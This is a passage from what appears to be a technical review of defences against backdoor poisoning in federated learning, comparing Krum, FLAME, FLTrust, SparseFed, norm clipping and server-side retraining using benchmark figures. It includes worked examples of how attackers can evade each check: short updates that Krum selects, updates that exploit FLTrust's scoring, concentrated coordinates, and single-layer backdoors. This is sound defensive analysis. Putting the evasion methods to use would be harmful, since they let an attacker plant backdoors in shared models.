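| Krum | Keeps the update closest to its neighbours | 29.1% | 9.0% | 61.8% |
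| Multi-Krum | Averages several such updates | 32.5% | 8.6% | 68.0% |
| FLAME | Groups updates by angle, clips to the median length, adds noise | 22.2% | 17.9% | 67.8% |

Norm clipping barely helped, but a large share of the clients were malicious: 4 of 20 in the runs with several passes of local training, and 24 of 50 in those with one local training step per round. All the clients took part in every round. In other experiments, a norm bound had already failed against similar shares of attackers. The bound may also have been too loose, since on MNIST with similar data across clients, the attacks succeeded 91.0% of the time with clipping and 90.9% without it. The clipping threshold is not given in the paper, which refers to its published code instead.

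These averages therefore show which defences add protection when between a fifth and a half of the clients are malicious. They provide little evidence about a deployment where the attacker controls 0.1% of clients.

The ranking also changes for untargeted attacks. Across the benchmark's eight untargeted attacks, average accuracy on MNIST was 77.9% with norm clipping, 62.4% with no defence, 58.4% with Krum and 57.2% with Multi-Krum. FLTrust did best, at 92.0%. An operator who replaced norm clipping with Krum to stop backdoors could therefore make the model more vulnerable to untargeted attacks.

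### Checking direction

FLTrust requires the server to have a small, clean dataset. In each round the server trains on it to get a reference update $g_0$, then gives each client's update $\Delta_i$ a trust score:

$$S_i = \max(0,\ \cos\theta_i)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the angle between the client's update and the reference. An update that points away from the reference gets a score of zero, so the server ignores it. FLTrust also controls length, because the server rescales the other updates to the length of the reference before averaging them, weighted by their scores.

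The check worked much better on digits than on photographs. The average success rate of the targeted attacks fell from 75.6% with norm clipping to 18.8% with FLTrust on MNIST, but only from 54.5% to 46.3% on CIFAR-10. FLTrust's protection against targeted attacks also weakened considerably when Zhang and colleagues increased the number of attackers among 50 clients from 5 to 24.

An attacker who can predict the reference may gain from the scoring. Suppose the reference has length 2, and each of nine honest updates has a cosine of 0.1 with it. The attacker wants to move the model at right angles to the reference, so it sends an equal mixture of the reference direction and its own. This update has a cosine of about 0.71 with the reference, so it gets 44% of the total weight. After rescaling, it moves the model by about 0.62 in the malicious direction. With plain averaging and a norm bound of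 2, the attacker could move the model by at most 0.2 in that direction.

Real attackers would have to estimate the reference, perhaps from recent changes to the global model, so their advantage would be smaller. But an update with a positive cosine can still be harmful, because it can contain both useful training and a backdoor.

A finer check of direction has a similar weakness. AlignIns checks an update's overall direction and whether the signs of its largest coordinates match those of most clients, and it also clips updates. Fenaux and colleagues designed an attack in which a malicious client trains the largest coordinates on clean data and puts the backdoor in the smaller ones. The attack might get past AlignIns, but they haven't tested it, so we don't know how well it works.

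The RFLPA protocol also compares each client's update with a trusted reference, but does so under secure aggregation. FLTrust's plaintext results suggest what protection such a comparison can add, though they don't measure RFLPA.

### Restricting the coordinates

Panda and colleagues propose SparseFed, a defence in which clients clip their updates and the server, after averaging, applies only the largest coordinates of the combined update. The server doesn't have to see individual updates to do this, so the method suits secure aggregation.

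Neurotoxin is a natural test for this defence because it gets past a norm bound by changing the weights that honest clients change least, and the server is most likely to drop changes to those weights. Whether the malicious changes survive depends on how the attacker distributes them.

Suppose a model has a million parameters, and the server applies only the 1,000 largest changes. The norm bound is 3 and one of the 30 clients is an attacker, so the attacker can shift the average by up to 0.1. If it spreads this shift evenly, each parameter changes by 0.0001. Even if the server applies 1,000 of those changes, their combined norm is only about 0.003, or 3% of the original shift.

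If the attacker instead concentrates the same shift on 100 parameters, each changes by 0.01, and all of those changes would survive if most honest changes were around 0.0001. An L-infinity bound would make this harder. If it limited each coordinate of a client's update to 0.01, the attacker could shift any one parameter by only about 0.0003, and 1,000 surviving changes would have a combined length of about 0.01.

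A server can save the small changes it leaves out of one round and add them to the next round's total, so that small but consistent improvements eventually reach the model. A backdoor on rare inputs could build up in the same way. If the server discards the small changes instead, honest users with rare data may lose their influence along with the attacker.

Neither the benchmark nor the experiments by Fenaux and colleagues include SparseFed, so neither measures how adding sparsification to clipping changes Neurotoxin's success rate.

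### Comparing clients with each other

In an appendix, *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* reports that Krum, Multi-Krum and the coordinate-wise median were very effective against Anticipate, an attack that gets past a tight norm bound, and against an ordinary scaled backdoor. Both attacks succeeded against trimmed mean, although the backdoors didn't last as long.

Krum, Multi-Krum and the median also noticeably reduced normal accuracy, while trimmed mean reduced it less. The paper suggests this loss may explain why operators have been slow to adopt such defences. The experiment used each rule in place of the norm bound, so it doesn't show how well the two would work together. It also tested Anticipate without adapting it to the new rules.

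An attacker can reverse the advantage of a more elaborate check by adapting to it. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Wang and colleagues, with one attacker among ten clients in every tenth round, Krum and Multi-Krum largely blocked the edge-case backdoor when the attacker only poisoned its data, while clipping and the geometric median let it through. When the attacker also kept its model close to the global one, the backdoor got past all four defences, and Krum made the attack stronger.

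Krum can select an attacker's update because it is shorter than the honest ones. Suppose nine honest updates have length 2 and are all at right angles, so any two are about 2.8 apart. An attacker sends an update of length 0.5 at right angles to them all. It is only about 2.1 from each honest update, so it has the closest neighbours and Krum selects it.

The server then applies this update alone, which moves the model by 0.5 in the malicious direction and discards the honest clients' updates for that round. With a norm bound of 2 and plain averaging over the ten clients, the same attacker could move the model by at most 0.2. With 1,000 clients per round, that limit would fall to 0.002, while an update that Krum selected would still move the model by its full length. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker whom Krum selects achieves model replacement without scaling up its update.

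A norm check before Krum wouldn't prevent this attack, because the malicious update has a small norm. Multi-Krum could still select the update, but would dilute it by averaging it with others.

These results are consistent with Krum's good performance in the benchmark, which used existing attacks with fixed settings. Many of those attacks send updates that differ clearly from honest ones. Krum is good at excluding such updates, but an attacker who knows the rule can avoid sending them.

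### Honest clients with unusual data

Krum can also exclude honest clients. Wang and colleagues divided photos of Southwest planes between an attacker, who labelled them as trucks, and ten honest clients, who labelled them correctly. The attacker poisoned its data but did not otherwise manipulate its update. Krum never selected an update from these eleven clients. Multi-Krum occasionally did, but only when several of these honest clients were in the same round.

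A second experiment measured the effect on the model, using 90 clients that had similar data and all took part in every round. One honest client also had 588 correctly labelled photos of WOW Airlines planes, which don't appear in CIFAR-10. An attacker poisoned its own data for 50 consecutive rounds.

Krum kept the backdoor out, but it also rejected updates from the client with the WOW planes, and the model classified those planes poorly. Without a defence, the model classified them better but also learned the backdoor.

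The effect should be milder under a norm bound, because clipping keeps part of a long update. In the example with nine updates of length 2, an honest client's update of length 4 would be about 4.5 away from each of the others, so Krum would never select it. A bound of 2 would halve the update but keep it in the average.

The benchmark also shows that Krum and Multi-Krum can reduce overall accuracy when clients' data differ, though Multi-Krum's effect depends heavily on how clients train. On CIFAR-10 with one local training step per round, accuracy during targeted attacks was 74.7% with norm clipping, 52.0% with Multi-Krum and 44.6% with Krum. With several passes of local training, Multi-Krum reached 71.9%, slightly above norm clipping's 70.1%, and its average attack success rate was 8.2%, compared with 58.3% for norm clipping.

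### Backdoors in a single layer

Checks that compare whole updates can miss a change to one critical layer. Zhuang and colleagues found that copying one layer's poisoned weights into a clean model can install a backdoor. An attacker can therefore train one model honestly and another with the backdoor, then send the honest update with only the critical layer replaced by the backdoored version.

Suppose an update changes ten layers, each by a vector of length 1. The whole update then has a length of about 3.2. If the attacker reverses one layer's change, the length stays the same, and the cosine between the new update and the original is 0.8. If different clients' changes are at right angles in every layer, the altered update is also as far from every other client's update as the original was. A norm check, Krum and a comparison of overall angles would all give much the same result for the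 altered update as for the honest one.

FLTrust would probably accept this update too, because nine of its ten layers come from ordinary training and can give the whole update a positive cosine similarity with the reference.

The server could compare each layer separately, which would make it harder to hide an unusual layer among normal ones. It could also bound each layer's norm separately. In the example, an overall bound of 3.2 would let the attacker change the critical layer by 3.2, while a layer bound of 1 would allow less than a third of that. But a change that works within the layer's bound would still pass.

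### Attackers who adapt

Fenaux and colleagues tested seven defences, including plain norm bounding, against an attacker who knows the defence, its settings and every honest update in the round. The tests used 20 clients, all holding CIFAR-10 images. The table shows how many clients had to be malicious for the backdoor to work more than half the time.

| Defence | Malicious clients needed, of 20 | Backdoor success with that number |
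|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99.6% |
| Norm bound | 1 | 90.5% |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3% |
| Median of means | 2 | 99.8% |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9% |

Median of means averages small random groups of updates, then takes the median of those averages. Multi-Metrics scores updates by two kinds of distance and by angle, then keeps the 30% with the best scores.

By this measure, defeating FLAME, which combines clipping, grouping and noise, took only one more malicious client than defeating a norm bound. FLAME did better in other settings. Defeating it took four malicious clients when clients' data differed and eight on MNIST. With eight malicious clients on CIFAR-10, the backdoor succeeded at least 98% of the time under every defence in the table.

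The attacker's knowledge helped it more against Krum than against the norm bound. Against the norm bound, the attacker only rescaled its update to the permitted length, which any client that knows the bound can do. Against Krum, it used the honest updates to calculate how far it could move from their average and still be selected. A real client can't see those updates, so the table probably makes Krum look weaker against practical attacks than it is.

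The evidence doesn't fully support Fenaux and colleagues' conclusion that one attacker breaks norm bounding at any threshold that still allows useful training. Their attacker had a 5% share of every round, and they give no value for the bound. Lycklama and colleagues found usable bounds that stopped a backdoor on common inputs with one attacker among 30 or 40 clients. Fenaux and colleagues' result is a reason for caution in small federations, but it doesn't show that the bound fails when attackers rarely take part.

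### Repairing the model after averaging

The most useful addition to a norm bound in these experiments was further training on the server, rather than another check on updates. Fenaux and colleagues trained the averaged model on 2,000 clean images, about 4% of the training data. They began with a high learning rate to disrupt any backdoor and clipped the gradients to keep the training stable.

The Hammer and Anvil theory classifies backdoors by the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one. Filtering and clipping work best when this distance is large, while further training can remove small changes without ruining the model. Combining further training with filtering or clipping should therefore narrow the range of distances at which a backdoor can succeed.

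Further training and the norm bound each failed against one attacker when used alone. Together, they failed only when four of the 20 clients were attackers, and the backdoor then succeeded 67.9% of the time. Further training protected better when added to FLAME, Krum or Multi-Metrics. With eight attackers, the backdoor succeeded 13.7% of the time with FLAME, 26.9% with Krum and 35.5% with Multi-Metrics. Normal accuracy with these three combinations was between 75% and 80%, compared with 86.3% for the norm bound alone against eight attackers.

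Fenaux and colleagues call these three combinations undefeated, but a backdoor that works on a third of its inputs could still be useful to an attacker. They also tested each combination only against the attack they had designed for its first defence. They argue that the attack that pushes as far as possible past the first defence is also the best against the pair. This argument assumes that only distance matters, but Neurotoxin and Anticipate make backdoors more durable by choosing a better direction. An attacker with some clean data could simulate the server's further training and choose an update that survives it.

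Combining a norm bound with further training is especially relevant to secure aggregation, because the server can do the extra training without seeing any client's update. The FLAME, Krum and Multi-Metrics combinations would require a protocol that compares hidden updates.

The server does need clean data that resemble the clients' data, which may be hard to get for private messages or medical records. The reported tests also don't cover naturally rare inputs such as Southwest planes. If the server's data contain no such planes, the extra training might weaken a backdoor on them by disturbing the model's weights, but it could equally erase what the model had learned about them from honest clients.
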